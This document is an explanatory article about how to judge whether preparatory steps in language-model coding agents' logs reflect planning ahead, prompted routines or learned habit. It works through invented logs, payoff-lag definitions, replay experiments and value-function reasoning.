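# Preparatory actions in AI agent logs as evidence of planning ahead

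## Language-model agents, their logs and the question of planning ahead

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out parts of that text as commands, such as opening a file or running a program, and returns the results to the model. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop repeats until it treats the task as complete. Much of the research concerns coding agents, which take a request in plain language, navigate existing code, change it and check the result.

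Language-model agents often take steps that are useful only because of a later step, such as opening a file needed at the very end, installing a testing tool before there is anything to test, or copying a database before changing it. These are preparatory actions. When a person takes such steps, observers usually assume the person was thinking ahead. That assumption is less safe for an agent, because its model was trained on an enormous amount of programming work and could have learned to take the step without thinking about what comes next.

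### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a task. The software first assembles a prompt, the text given to the model, from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request. The model returns either a final reply or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool request.

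Models keep nothing from one call to the next, so the software has to rebuild and resend the relevant history every time (Valente, 2026, *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*). At step 12, the model's input contains the request, the instructions and whatever the software has kept of steps 1 to 11. It contains what step 30 will require only by implication. If the choice at step 12 suits step 30, the model may have worked out the connection during that one call. Its training may also have left it with a tendency that happens to fit, or the instructions may have told it what to do.

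Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, split each pass through the loop into a thought (the text the agent writes about what it is doing), an action, and the result of that action. A whole run is then a sequence (t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), .... In practice, the thought may be missing, and one pass can contain several actions. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, illustrates its developer documentation with a bug fix in which the model requests a source file and its test file together. Anthropic calls a single pass a "turn", whereas Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Calling a single pass a "step" avoids this ambiguity.

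The harness is the software around the model. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word to the tack that connects a horse to a cart, with the model as the horse. By this definition, an agent harness needs the loop, a set of tools, some management of context (what enters the model's prompt and what drops out of it), and at least one control mechanism, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness with a Claude model inside it. "Harness" is also an older term for the program that runs a benchmark's tests. Some authors use "scaffold" for the part that exists before the model starts work, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses one term for both scaffold and harness, because in practice the harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents as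 it runs.

A harness can perform a preparatory action, or remove the benefit of one, without the model choosing it. Ark, Valente's small research agent, shows the model only the four most recent steps in detail, plus a summary that includes the names of files it has already read. The contents of a file opened at step 2 are therefore gone from the prompt by step 7, so an early read meant to help at step 10 no longer does. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a milder version. When a session nears the limit of the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, Claude Code replaces older history with a summary. Claude Code also automatically backs up each file before the model edits it, so that the user can undo the change.

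### What a log looks like

A log, or trajectory, is the ordered record of an agent's actions, their results and any text the agent wrote between them. Claude Code automatically saves one to a plain-text file on the user's computer. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, compare what different logging systems capture. Some record the inputs and results of each operation, some record runtime data such as timestamps and cost, and some record the agent's permissions. A log includes the agent's reasoning only if the system explicitly exposes it.

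The log below is invented. The task is to fix a bug in a small web shop. The monthly report adds refunds to the sales total instead of subtracting them, and the totals already in the shop's database are also wrong.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files in the project folder | Code files, a `tests` folder, `CONTRIBUTING.md`, `CHANGELOG.md`, `requirements-dev.txt`, `shop.db` |
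| 2 | Read `CONTRIBUTING.md` | Guidelines for contributors; among them, every fix needs a line in `CHANGELOG.md` that starts with the bug's number |
| 3 | Install the packages in `requirements-dev.txt` | The test runner and two other packages are now available |
| 4 | Search the code for "refund" | Matches in `totals.py` and `recalculate.py` |
| 5 | Read `totals.py` | Line 41 adds the refund to the total |
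| 6 | Edit line 41 so that it subtracts the refund | File saved |
| 7 | Run the tests | All 34 pass |
| 8 | Copy `shop.db` to `shop.db.bak` | Copy complete |
| 9 | Run `recalculate.py`, which rewrites the totals in `shop.db` | 212 rows changed, no errors |
| 10 | Add a line to `CHANGELOG.md` that starts with the bug's number | File saved |

Most of these steps serve the one right after them. The search at step 4 leads to the file at step 5, which leads to the edit at step 6. But the agent reads the rule about the changelog at step 2 and doesn't use it until step 10, and it doesn't use the packages from step 3 until step 7. The copy from step 8 would have let the agent restore the database if step 9 had garbled it, but step 9 goes well, so the agent never uses the copy.

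The agent may have opened the file in step 2 because it worked out that a finished fix would have to meet the project's rules, and that the file would contain them. Or it may have done so only because opening a file with that name is what usually happens near the start of a session like this one. The line in the log would be the same either way, and the same is true of steps 3 and 8.

### Lookahead, learned habit and prompted routine

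Lookahead means choosing an action by working out, at that moment, what it will lead to. Some researchers build this in as an explicit procedure. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a planner in which a language model proposes several candidate actions, and a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond, forecasts the state each would produce. The language model then compares the forecasts and picks the action to take. With five candidates, each step takes seven model calls, compared with one for an ordinary agent. Most coding agents in common use have no such procedure. If the agent in the invented log looked ahead at step 2, it did so within a single call, either in reasoning text it generated before acting or in the computation that produced the action.

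A learned habit is an action that an agent takes in response to a familiar cue, such as a file name or the start of a session, because training rewarded the action or showed it often. The agent does not work out the consequences. Psychologists first distinguished habits from goal-directed actions, and designers of artificial agents have borrowed the distinction. The agent in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) has a goal-directed controller, which predicts and evaluates the outcomes of candidate actions, and also habitual actions, which join the candidates when something triggers them. Any capacity for lookahead that a language model has also comes from training, so the difference is whether the choice depended, when it was made, on some estimate of what would follow.

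A prompted routine is an action that the agent takes because the instructions or the harness call for it. In Ark, for example, Valente noticed that the model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, and so added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, telling it to read every file before modifying it. After that change, a read before an edit in Ark's logs reflects the prompt and is hardly any evidence of foresight. Users add rules of their own, often in a file called `AGENTS.md` that may explain how to build and test the project. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go stale as models improve, so an agent may be told to do something it would have done anyway.

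One action can have more than one of these sources. For example, a user may tell the agent to "back up first", and the agent may still have to work out which of five files the next command puts at risk.

### Why the answer matters

If the agent in the invented log copied the database from habit, the cue was probably the file's `.db` ending or a script that rewrites rows. The same agent may not save the settings of an online payment service before running a script that changes them, because nothing there looks like a database file, although the old settings would be just as hard to recover. An agent that worked out the consequences of a failed change would save the settings first. Claude Code's automatic copies would not help here, because they cover only files, and Anthropic warns that they cannot reverse actions on remote systems.

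An agent may also prepare out of habit when the task doesn't require it, for example by installing a full set of testing packages to correct a spelling mistake in a comment. The harness then sends the useless output again at every later step, along with the rest of the accumulated history. Bolin explains that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation when the start of the prompt stays the same, which avoids much of the repeated computation. The output still takes up room in the context window.

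Developers are most at risk from mistaking an agent's habits for planning ahead. A developer who has watched an agent work carefully on a hundred familiar tasks may trust it with an unfamiliar one that allows only one attempt.

### Why logs are the natural evidence

Reading the model's reasoning, or looking inside the network while it chooses, would settle the matter directly, but outsiders mostly cannot do either with the leading commercial models. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the thinking text its models return is a summary, never the raw reasoning, and that many of its models return no such text by default. Bolin's sample entries from Codex show a short summary of the reasoning next to an encrypted block, which OpenAI can decrypt on its servers but the user cannot. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this internal reasoning helps the model plan and use its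 tools, so the lack of access matters to anyone studying planning. Outsiders also cannot see the network's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, unless the company publishes the model's weights.

Agent logs exist in very large numbers. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 sessions of agents at work on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep and share code, with about 75.6 million log entries. The sessions come from jobs that developers actually assigned, and they include failures. An agent on GitHub submits its work as a pull request, a package of changes for others to review. The pull request doesn't show which files the agent read before editing or which commands it ran, so anyone looking for preparation needs the log. Benchmarks have also produced large collections. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting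 Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models, and *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses 64,380 runs from public submissions to the SWE-bench family of tests.

The best-known member of that family, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 problems from real GitHub bug reports and requests in 12 Python projects, which engineers reviewed for fairness. The agent must change the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because many of its tests rejected correct fixes and leading models had seen some of the solutions in training (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). An agent may therefore open the right file early only because it remembers the answer.

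The GitHub collection also has gaps. Nearly all of its sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, and about a quarter have no model name recorded. Among the rest, the most common models are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. The session record often lacks the user's instruction file. The file may be somewhere in the log, but Richards and colleagues warn that such context can be hard to extract reliably. Without it, a routine the user prompted looks like the agent's own initiative.

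Badertdinov and Golubev claim only to describe observable workflows, not internal reasoning. Wang and colleagues take a similar view of the whole field, arguing that a detailed log does not necessarily contain enough evidence for the conclusion an analyst wants to draw. A single log is limited as evidence of lookahead because it records only what happened. It shows that the agent read the guidelines at step 2 and used them at step 10, but not whether the agent would have read them in a project with no changelog to update. To find that out, a researcher has to remove the later need and run the task again.

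## What counts as a preparatory action and how to find one in a log

Before researchers can remove a later need and rerun the task, they have to know which steps in the log were preparation, and for what. An action at step t is preparatory, with a payoff lag of k, if it meets three conditions:

- Use: step t+k is the first later step that uses the action's result.
- No progress: the action brings the task no closer to completion by itself.
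- Need: step t+k would fail, or cost more, without the action.

The payoff lag of the action at step t is k = min U(t) − t, where U(t) is the set of later steps that use the action's result. If U(t) is empty, the payoff lag is undefined.

Installing the test packages in the web-shop log meets the use condition. The agent installs them at step 3, and the test run at step 7 is the first command to rely on them, so the payoff lag is 4. Opening a file that no later step draws on fails the condition. The harness sends earlier results back to the model at every step, so in a loose sense each step uses everything before it. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, a scheme for turning agent logs into graphs, calls this the full-history assumption. Under it, a run of n steps would have n(n−1)/2 links, or 66 for a 12-step run, and every payoff lag would be 1. To avoid this, a step counts as using an earlier result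 only if its command works on something the earlier step produced or contains information that came from it.

A step makes progress if the user would have more of what they requested were the run to stop right after it. After the installation, the shop's totals are as wrong as before, so the step makes no progress and the condition holds. The edit to `totals.py` fails the condition because it is the fix itself, even though the test run uses the edited file. The answer depends on the request. If the user had asked for a working test setup, installing the packages would have been the task. Neth and Müller (2008) argue in *Thinking by Doing and Doing by Thinking* that an action can only be classified relative to a particular goal.

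The installation also meets the need condition, since the test command fails without the packages. An action fails the condition if the later step would have worked without it. For example, an agent might create an output folder at step 4, then at step 9 run a program that creates the folder itself if it is missing. The comparison is with a case where the action never happens, rather than one where it happens later. The web-shop agent could have read the contributor guidelines just as easily at step 9 as at step 2, so that read meets the need condition even though reading early gained nothing. The database copy had to be made before the script ran, because the old totals are gone afterward.

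A lag of 1 satisfies the definition, but an agent needs very little foresight to open a file and edit it at the next step. Longer lags are therefore more interesting as evidence of planning ahead.

### Linking each result to its first use

The invented log below has 12 steps. A library has extended its loans from 14 days to 21. The user asks the agent to update the program, correct the due dates already in the database and get the change ready for release.

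| Step | Action and result | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project folder | Folder | Nothing |
| 2 | Open `RELEASING.md`, where the maintainers ask for a file called `NOTES-next.md` with every release | `RELEASING.md` | Nothing |
| 3 | Open `settings.toml`, which holds the email settings | `settings.toml` | Nothing |
| 4 | Install the packages in `requirements-dev.txt` | `requirements-dev.txt` | Test runner, two other packages |
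| 5 | Open `loans.py`, which sets the loan period and the date format | `loans.py` | Nothing |
| 6 | Change the loan period from 14 to 21 | `loans.py` | `loans.py` |
| 7 | Write `fix_dates.py`, a throwaway script that adds seven days to every due date | Nothing | `fix_dates.py` |
| 8 | Run the tests; all pass | `loans.py`, tests, test runner | Nothing |
| 9 | Copy `loans.db` to `loans.db.bak` | `loans.db` | `loans.db.bak` |
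| 10 | Run `fix_dates.py`; 340 due dates change | `fix_dates.py`, `loans.db` | `loans.db` |
| 11 | Look up three loans; the due dates are right | `loans.db` | Nothing |
| 12 | Write `NOTES-next.md` | Nothing | `NOTES-next.md` |

The procedure starts with the two right-hand columns, and the text of a command isn't always enough to fill them in. The command at step 10 names only the script, so the analyst has to read the script to learn that it opens `loans.db`. Zhao therefore grades every link by how the analyst knows about it. A link is observed if the log shows the access, declared if someone added logging to record it, and inferred if it rests on an assumption.

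The next task is to link each result to its first later use. For files, Zhao links each access to the most recent earlier access to the same file. This rule fails at step 10 of the library log, where the script opens `loans.db` just after the agent opened it to make a backup. The rule would link the two steps and give the backup a lag of 1, even though the script uses nothing that the copying produced. Zhao warns that such a link shows that both steps accessed the same file but doesn't prove that the later one relied on the earlier one. It is safer to link two steps only when the later one reads something the earlier one wrote or revealed.

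Reads are harder to link to later steps, because only information passes from one step to the other. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) links an output to a later command only if both contain the same identifier, such as a file name, path or web address, and the match is unique. This rule would catch the link from step 2 to step 12, because `NOTES-next.md` appears in the release guidelines and nowhere else before the agent writes the file. It would miss the link from step 5 to step 7, where the agent reuses a date format. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a system that also collects looser evidence, such as shared values and search terms, and has a language model revise the draft links. The system keeps those guesses separate from the exact matches.

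Automatic links need checking by hand. According to Zhao, no large collection of agent logs has verified labels for what each step relied on. Zhao also tested whether the links help predict which runs fail. Rewiring the links, while keeping the number of earlier steps that each step depended on, did not make the predictions statistically significantly worse in any of six collections. The test was limited because the rewiring could not change two of the four features used for prediction. The runs were also short and mostly relied on recent steps, so the accuracy of long links, which matter most for preparation, remains untested.

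Once the links are identified, the lags can be calculated by subtraction. The table omits steps 6, 10 and 12, which do what the user asked for. Its last column is for the final part of the procedure, deleting one step and rerunning the other recorded commands.

| Step | First later use | Payoff lag | Rerun without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the folder | Step 2 | 1 | Nothing breaks |
| 2. Open `RELEASING.md` | Step 12 | 10 | Nothing breaks |
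| 3. Open `settings.toml` | None | None | Nothing breaks |
| 4. Install packages | Step 8 | 4 | Step 8 fails: no test runner |
| 5. Open `loans.py` | Step 6, then step 7 | 1 | Nothing breaks |
| 7. Write `fix_dates.py` | Step 10 | 3 | Step 10 fails: no script |
| 8. Run the tests | None | None | Nothing breaks |
| 9. Copy `loans.db` | None | None | Nothing breaks |
| 11. Look up three loans | None | None | Nothing breaks |

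### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this kind of replay in *TrajEvolve* to find wasted steps in successful runs. They delete a step, rerun the remaining commands and note which of them become impossible. In one example from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate through text, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It opens two drawers without finding a knife, finds one on the countertop, takes it at step 5, walks to the sink, cleans it at step 7 and delivers it at step 9. Steps 7 and 9 become impossible without step 5, so taking the knife has a payoff lag of 2. The task still succeeds without the drawer searches, so Wen and colleagues label them redundant. Deleting step 7 makes no later command impossible, but the task fails because the knife is dirty, so cleaning it is direct progress.

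Replaying the recorded commands confirms only two preparatory actions in the library log, steps 4 and 7. It doesn't confirm the read of `RELEASING.md`, which has the longest lag, because the recorded command at step 12 already contains the name of the notes file and runs whether or not the agent opened the guidelines. Because of this limit, Wen and colleagues don't apply their test to steps that only gather information, and label them all necessary by default.

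To test a read, the analyst has to make the agent repeat its later choices without the information the read returned. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes such an experiment on agents that search for documents. The experiment removes one of the ten documents the agent received at some step, leaves everything before that step unchanged, and lets the agent continue. In the library log, the analyst would remove step 2 and its output from the prompt, let the agent continue from step 3, and check whether it still writes `NOTES-next.md`.

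One rerun is weak evidence, because a model can choose differently each time it receives the same prompt. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that models on a provider's servers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so Shah reruns the agent many times and compares how often each outcome occurs. The reruns also need a control group, because an agent continuing from step 3 makes every later choice again, and the result can change for reasons unrelated to the missing read.

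*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, using a four-step example where the true causes are known. Half the final score comes directly from a lookup, and half from a later tool call that repeats the lookup's value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The other two steps have no effect on the score. On a run that scored 1, redrawing the first of these two steps and everything after it lowered the expected score by 0.5, as much as redrawing the lookup did. If the analyst also reruns the agent equally often from the same point with the read left in, the difference between the two groups is due to the read.

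Finding no difference also doesn't prove that a step had no effect. In Mahale's example, holding the later randomness fixed correctly gives the idle steps an effect of zero. But in the one run in ten where the tool call reverses the lookup, the two halves of the score cancel out, so the lookup also seems to have no effect.

Mahale also objects to deleting the action, because this can put the agent in a situation it would never normally meet, and prefers to have the model choose the action again. That works badly for habitual actions. If the agent opens `RELEASING.md` every time, the new choice is always the same as the old one, so the measured effect is zero however much the read matters. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instead replaces the action with a different one. It resets the environment to the moment before the step, executes the replacement, and lets the agent regenerate everything that follows,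 several times. For the library log, the replacement could be opening a file of similar length that has nothing to do with releases.

All of these methods need an environment the analyst can reset. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. If `fix_dates.py` had also emailed the library's members about their new due dates, nobody could repeat step 10 on the real system.

### Backups that nobody restores

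The copy at step 9 has no later use, no payoff lag, and no effect on the replay, so it isn't preparatory by the definition so far. Yet most people would call backing up a database before a risky change a clear case of preparation.

A backup is an insurance action, useful only if something goes wrong. Nothing went wrong in the recorded run, so the analyst has to apply the three conditions to a run in which the risky step fails. Suppose the script at step 10 had garbled the dates. The agent would have noticed at step 11 and restored the copy at step 12, which gives the backup a lag of 3. Without the copy, the agent would have had to reconstruct 340 due dates some other way, or give up.

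Let p be the chance that the risky step fails, L the number of steps needed to recover without a copy, r the number needed to restore from the copy, and c the number needed to make it. The backup is worth making if p(L − r) > c. With a 1-in-50 chance of failure, 200 steps to repair the dates by hand, two steps to restore them and one step to copy the file, the backup saves an expected 0.02 × 198, or about four steps, and takes only one. Making it was a good decision even though the agent never needed the copy.

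To test whether a copy helps, a researcher can reset the environment to just before step 10, swap in a script that garbles the dates, and let the agent continue, with the copy present in half of the reruns and missing in the other half. The results can show that a copy was worthless, as it would be if the agent made it after step 10, when the dates were already garbled. Copying `loans.py` by hand before editing it in Claude Code also adds little protection, because the harness already saves a version automatically. Later sections report measurements of how much saved copies help agents in practice.

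Judging backups by successful runs could also do harm if developers trained agents that way. Wen and colleagues lower the reward for a successful run in proportion to its share of redundant steps. Their agents do simulated chores and shopping, where backups rarely come up. But copying a database changes the environment, and the task still succeeds without the copy, so their procedure would label that step redundant. A coding agent trained with the same penalty would lose reward for every backup it turned out not to need.

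### Unused reads, double uses and luck

The agent opens `settings.toml` at step 3 and never uses what it finds. This read isn't preparatory, and unlike the backup, it doesn't become preparatory if a later step fails. It may still have been reasonable, since the agent couldn't know what the file contained without opening it.

The agent reads `loans.py` at step 5 and uses its contents twice, at step 6 to find the line to edit and at step 7 to get the date format. The definition measures lag to the first use, so the lag here is 1. Measuring to the last use could overstate how far ahead the agent planned, since the edit at step 6 was reason enough to open the file. An analyst can record both lags and base any claim about planning on the shorter one.

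If the agent had opened `RELEASING.md` again at step 11, the information it used at step 12 would probably have come from that second read, and the first read would not have helped.

Suppose `settings.toml` had contained a line that makes the program email every member whose due date changes, and the agent had switched the emails off just before running the script. Step 3 would then meet all three conditions, even though the agent would have chosen it with the same information as before and only the file's contents would differ. The definition classifies actions by their results, so it includes steps that turned out to be useful by luck as well as those taken with foresight.

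An analyst can judge whether an action was probably lucky by checking what the model's prompt contained when the agent acted. At step 2 the prompt contained a request to get the change ready for release and the filename `RELEASING.md`, so the agent had reason to expect the file to matter. At step 3 nothing in the prompt pointed to emails, which makes luck more likely. An agent that opens every file will also make more useful reads by chance than one that opens few, so an analyst should report the number of preparatory reads alongside the number of reads that turned out not to be useful.

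### Acting in order to know

Cognitive scientists use the related term "epistemic action" for a physical action whose main function is to improve thinking, by reducing the memory, the number of mental steps or the risk of error involved. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied such actions in people playing the video game Tetris, in which players steer falling shapes into place. A player may push a shape to the side of the screen and back, which leaves the game as it was but can give the player information worth the lost time. A pragmatic action, by contrast, mainly serves to bring the person physically closer to a goal.

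Some of Kirsh and Maglio's everyday examples of epistemic actions are also preparatory, such as leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder or scouting unfamiliar ground before deciding where to camp. But "epistemic" describes what an action is for, while "preparatory" describes when it becomes useful. Looking up three loans at step 11 is epistemic because the agent learns whether the script worked, but it isn't preparatory, because no later step uses the answer. Installing packages at step 4 is preparatory but gives the agent almost no new information. It isn't pragmatic in their sense either, because it brings the goal no closer.

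An undone or unused step isn't necessarily wasted. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that Tetris players undid a larger share of their moves as they improved.

Exploration is looking around without any particular later step in mind, like opening the two drawers in the knife task. It is usually epistemic, and it is also preparatory when the agent happens to find something it uses later. Telling it apart from a targeted read requires knowing the agent's purpose, which the command alone doesn't show. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the idea of epistemic action to language-model agents and concludes that a log would have to include not only the tool calls but also the decision the agent was facing, the evidence it had before and after the action, and the change it expected. Few logs contain that information. Preparatory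 actions can be identified without it because their definition depends only on what later steps used, but for the same reason the definition can't exclude luck.

### Graphectory and TraceProbe

Two published tools convert raw logs into a form that a program can analyse. Neither looks for preparatory actions, but both do part of the work needed to find them.

Graphectory turns a log into a graph in which each distinct action is a point. Some links join consecutive actions, and others join actions on nested locations, such as a folder and a file inside it. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four older models (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-small and Claude Sonnet 4). If the agent reopened `RELEASING.md` at step 11, the graph would show a loop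 back to step 2, a useful sign that the agent hadn't carried forward what it read. But no link records that one action used another's result, so the graph wouldn't connect step 2 directly to step 12.

Graphectory also sorts actions into phases: finding the problem (localization), changing the code (patching) and checking the change (validation). Some labels depend on whether the agent has already changed any code, so a test run counts as localization before the first code change and as validation after it. By these rules, opening `RELEASING.md` and opening `loans.py` are both localization, although their lags are 10 and 1. Running `fix_dates.py` would count as validation because it is a Python program that runs after a code change, although it corrects the database. Writing the release notes would look like a return to patching.

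*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceProbe, which translates the logs of different harnesses into nine standard types of action, including file reads, file writes, searches and commands. It also records each action's target, which gives an analyst much of what they need to fill in the columns of reads and writes. It labels the outcomes of actions too, such as whether an edit survived to the end. On benchmark tasks, it records when the agent first read and first changed a file that the official fix changes, so it can detect an early read of the right source file.

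TraceProbe would probably misjudge the read of `RELEASING.md`, because it treats a file as relevant mainly if the official fix changes it or, outside benchmarks, if the agent's own edits to it persist. The agent never edits `RELEASING.md`, so the read with the longest payoff lag would get the same label as the pointless read of `settings.toml`.

TraceProbe's "fruitless exploration" detector flags runs with at least five reads of code in which at least four of the files never appear in a later editing step. Shu and colleagues ran it on 2,500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or GLM-5, all of which now have newer versions. It flagged 38.4% of successful runs and 47.2% of failed ones. These figures only roughly measure how often agents read files they don't use, because reading one file can inform an edit to another. The gap between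 successful and failed runs also partly reflects task difficulty, since the detector flagged 32.3% of runs on easy tasks and 56.0% on hard ones.

Counting action types loses even more information. The library log contains three file reads, three file writes, five commands and one folder listing. Among the five commands, installing packages has a payoff lag of 4, running the tests has no later use, and copying the database would have helped only after a failure that never happened. If the agent had copied the database after running the script instead of before, every count would be the same, but the copy would contain the altered dates and could not be used to undo a mistake.

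## How an agent can prepare without looking ahead

Reruns can confirm that a step was preparatory. If the library agent writes `NOTES-next.md` far more often when it has read `RELEASING.md`, the read served a later need. Concluding that the agent looked ahead when it opened the file takes five premises:

1. The agent took an action that paid off only at a later step.
2. The agent chose the action itself. The harness did not perform or force it, and the instructions did not call for it.
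3. The match between the action and the later need was not luck.
4. The agent chose the action because of its later benefit.
5. An agent can choose an action because of its later benefit only by working out that benefit at the time.

Reruns establish premise 1. Premises 2 to 4 hold for only some preparatory actions. Premise 5, which people rarely state, is false.

### Steps that come from the harness or the instructions

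Premise 2, that the agent chose the action itself, fails when the software around the model requires the preparation or does it. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) blocks any edit to a file the model has not read in the current session. A model that tries to edit first gets an error message, reads the file and tries again. If an analyst filters failed commands out of the log, the model appears to have chosen to read the file first. The harness also stores bulky old tool outputs outside the prompt so that the model can retrieve them later, an insurance action in which the model has no part. The four models in the study (three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Mistral Medium 3.5) rarely retrieved any of these outputs.

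Instructions can prompt preparation without forcing it. With its planning feature on, the same harness instructs the model to write a plan before its first action and includes the current plan in the prompt at every later step. A plan at the start of such a log shows only that the model followed a request. For the stronger models, the feature mainly reduced redundant checks after edits, which changed how thorough the agents appeared to be.

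The prompt for the research agent Ark tells it to read files before changing them, and the date of a log can matter because Valente added that rule in a revision. If Ark read a file first before the rule existed, that is some evidence about the model, because no explicit rule required it. The same action after the revision is much weaker evidence.

Prompted routines can also prove useful long after the agent carries them out. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent spend about ten weeks improving the design of an image-recognition network. Before each of roughly a hundred experiments, the agent wrote down its reasons, the planned change and the computing budget, and it drew on these entries when proposing later experiments. The workflow required the agent to write the entries and to read the log at the start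 of each session, though from the log alone they would look like careful preparation.

The same workflow made the agent look less far-sighted than it may have been. The rules required it to work on one design at a time, keeping a change if the result beat the current best and undoing it otherwise. Any agent that follows those rules will move in small steps, whatever it foresees. The agent almost always proposed a small change to its best design so far, but this does not show that it considered only the next gain. Once the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and allowed it to change code as well as settings, the share of its experiments that changed code rose from 2 in 42 to 16 in 21, with the same underlying model.

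Some of the caution did seem to come from the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed only safe ones for several rounds, even though the workflow allowed another bold attempt. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the caution partly to the workflow and partly to the model, but only as a hypothesis to test, because the evidence is a single run in which several conditions changed at once.

### Lucky reads

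Suppose a project has 20 files, including the release guidelines, and an agent opens eight at random in each run. It will open the guidelines in 40% of its runs. An analyst who searches the logs for preparatory reads will find one in each of those runs, because a read counts as preparatory if it turned out to be useful. To test premise 3, that the match was not luck, the analyst should look at every run in which the agent needed the guidelines and compare how often it opened them with the 40% expected by chance. If it opened them in 95 runs out of 100 while still opening only eight files each time, luck is not a plausible explanation.

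Luck is a better explanation for file reads than for most other preparation. An agent that acts at random might easily open one useful file out of 20, but it is much less likely to copy the right database just before the command that puts it at risk.

Training can also make an agent more likely to open certain kinds of files because it happened to open a useful one during a successful run. Because this kind of training often rewards a run as a whole, it can also reinforce steps that contributed nothing.

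### Familiar sequences

Premise 4 is that the agent chose the action because of its later benefit. This is false if the agent acted out of a learned habit, which it may have picked up from records of programmers at work. The programmers may have been thinking ahead when they opened the contributor guidelines early, but the agent only has to continue the pattern.

*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) measured how predictable such patterns are in 322 runs of an agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, with 6,014 tool calls in total. Without any information about earlier steps, the uncertainty about the next tool was 3.50 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the previous tool reduced it to 2.52 bits, or about six tools, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four. The agent looked around after 88.7% of its moves to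 a new place.

A similar pattern appeared in 15,980 sequences of calls to real online services. Given the current tool, the uncertainty about the next tool was 3.62 bits, compared with 10.64 bits if all 1,595 tools were equally likely. This comparison exaggerates the influence of the current tool, because some tools are used often regardless of which tool came before.

Jia and Li's AutoTool uses this regularity to save money. Before each call to the model, it looks up which tools have usually followed the last two and checks how well each candidate's description fits the agent's latest reasoning. If one candidate scores high enough and AutoTool can fill in its inputs, it runs the tool without calling the model. AutoTool has no means of predicting what an action would do. In ScienceWorld, with Llama 4 Scout as the model, it chose 690 of 2,316 actions this way, close to the 30% limit that Jia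 and Li had set. The agent's average progress through its tasks barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of AutoTool's mistakes shows how a habit can produce both useful and useless preparation. In the household simulation ALFWorld, an agent that had to put a clean spatula in a drawer walked to a sink. In earlier runs, agents had often opened a container after walking up to it, so AutoTool tried to open the sink. Opening a drawer on arrival is a preparatory action because it lets the agent put something inside later, but a sink has no lid or door to open.

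That mistake came from AutoTool's record of past sequences, not from the language model. Predictable behaviour also doesn't prove that the model acts from habit, because an agent that planned every step would still look around after entering a room if it needed to know what was there. Jia and Li's results make it plausible that many preparatory steps come from habit, but they don't show how many do.

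### Value that training has already stored

Even if an agent did choose an action because of its later benefit, it need not have worked out that benefit when it acted. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it did. Training then makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The return from step t is the sum of all the rewards from then until the run ends at step T:

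G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

The action-value function gives the average return for taking action a in situation s and then continuing in the agent's usual way:

q(s, a) = E[G_t | S_t = s, A_t = a]

If the agent makes the best possible choice at every later step, this becomes the optimal action value, q\*. It follows a rule that connects each step to the next:

q\*(s, a) = E[R_{t+1} + max_{a′} q\*(S_{t+1}, a′) | S_t = s, A_t = a]

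The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterward. That second value includes the value of the action after it, and so on to the end of the run. A benefit that arrives ten steps later is therefore already part of the current action's value.

An agent that has learned q\* can compare the values of the available actions and choose the highest. This choice is greedy, because the agent compares only its immediate options. It also gives the highest expected return over the whole run, because the values learned in training already include expected future rewards. The agent will therefore read the files it needs, install the necessary packages and make worthwhile backups without predicting what any action will do, or even knowing how the environment responds to its actions.

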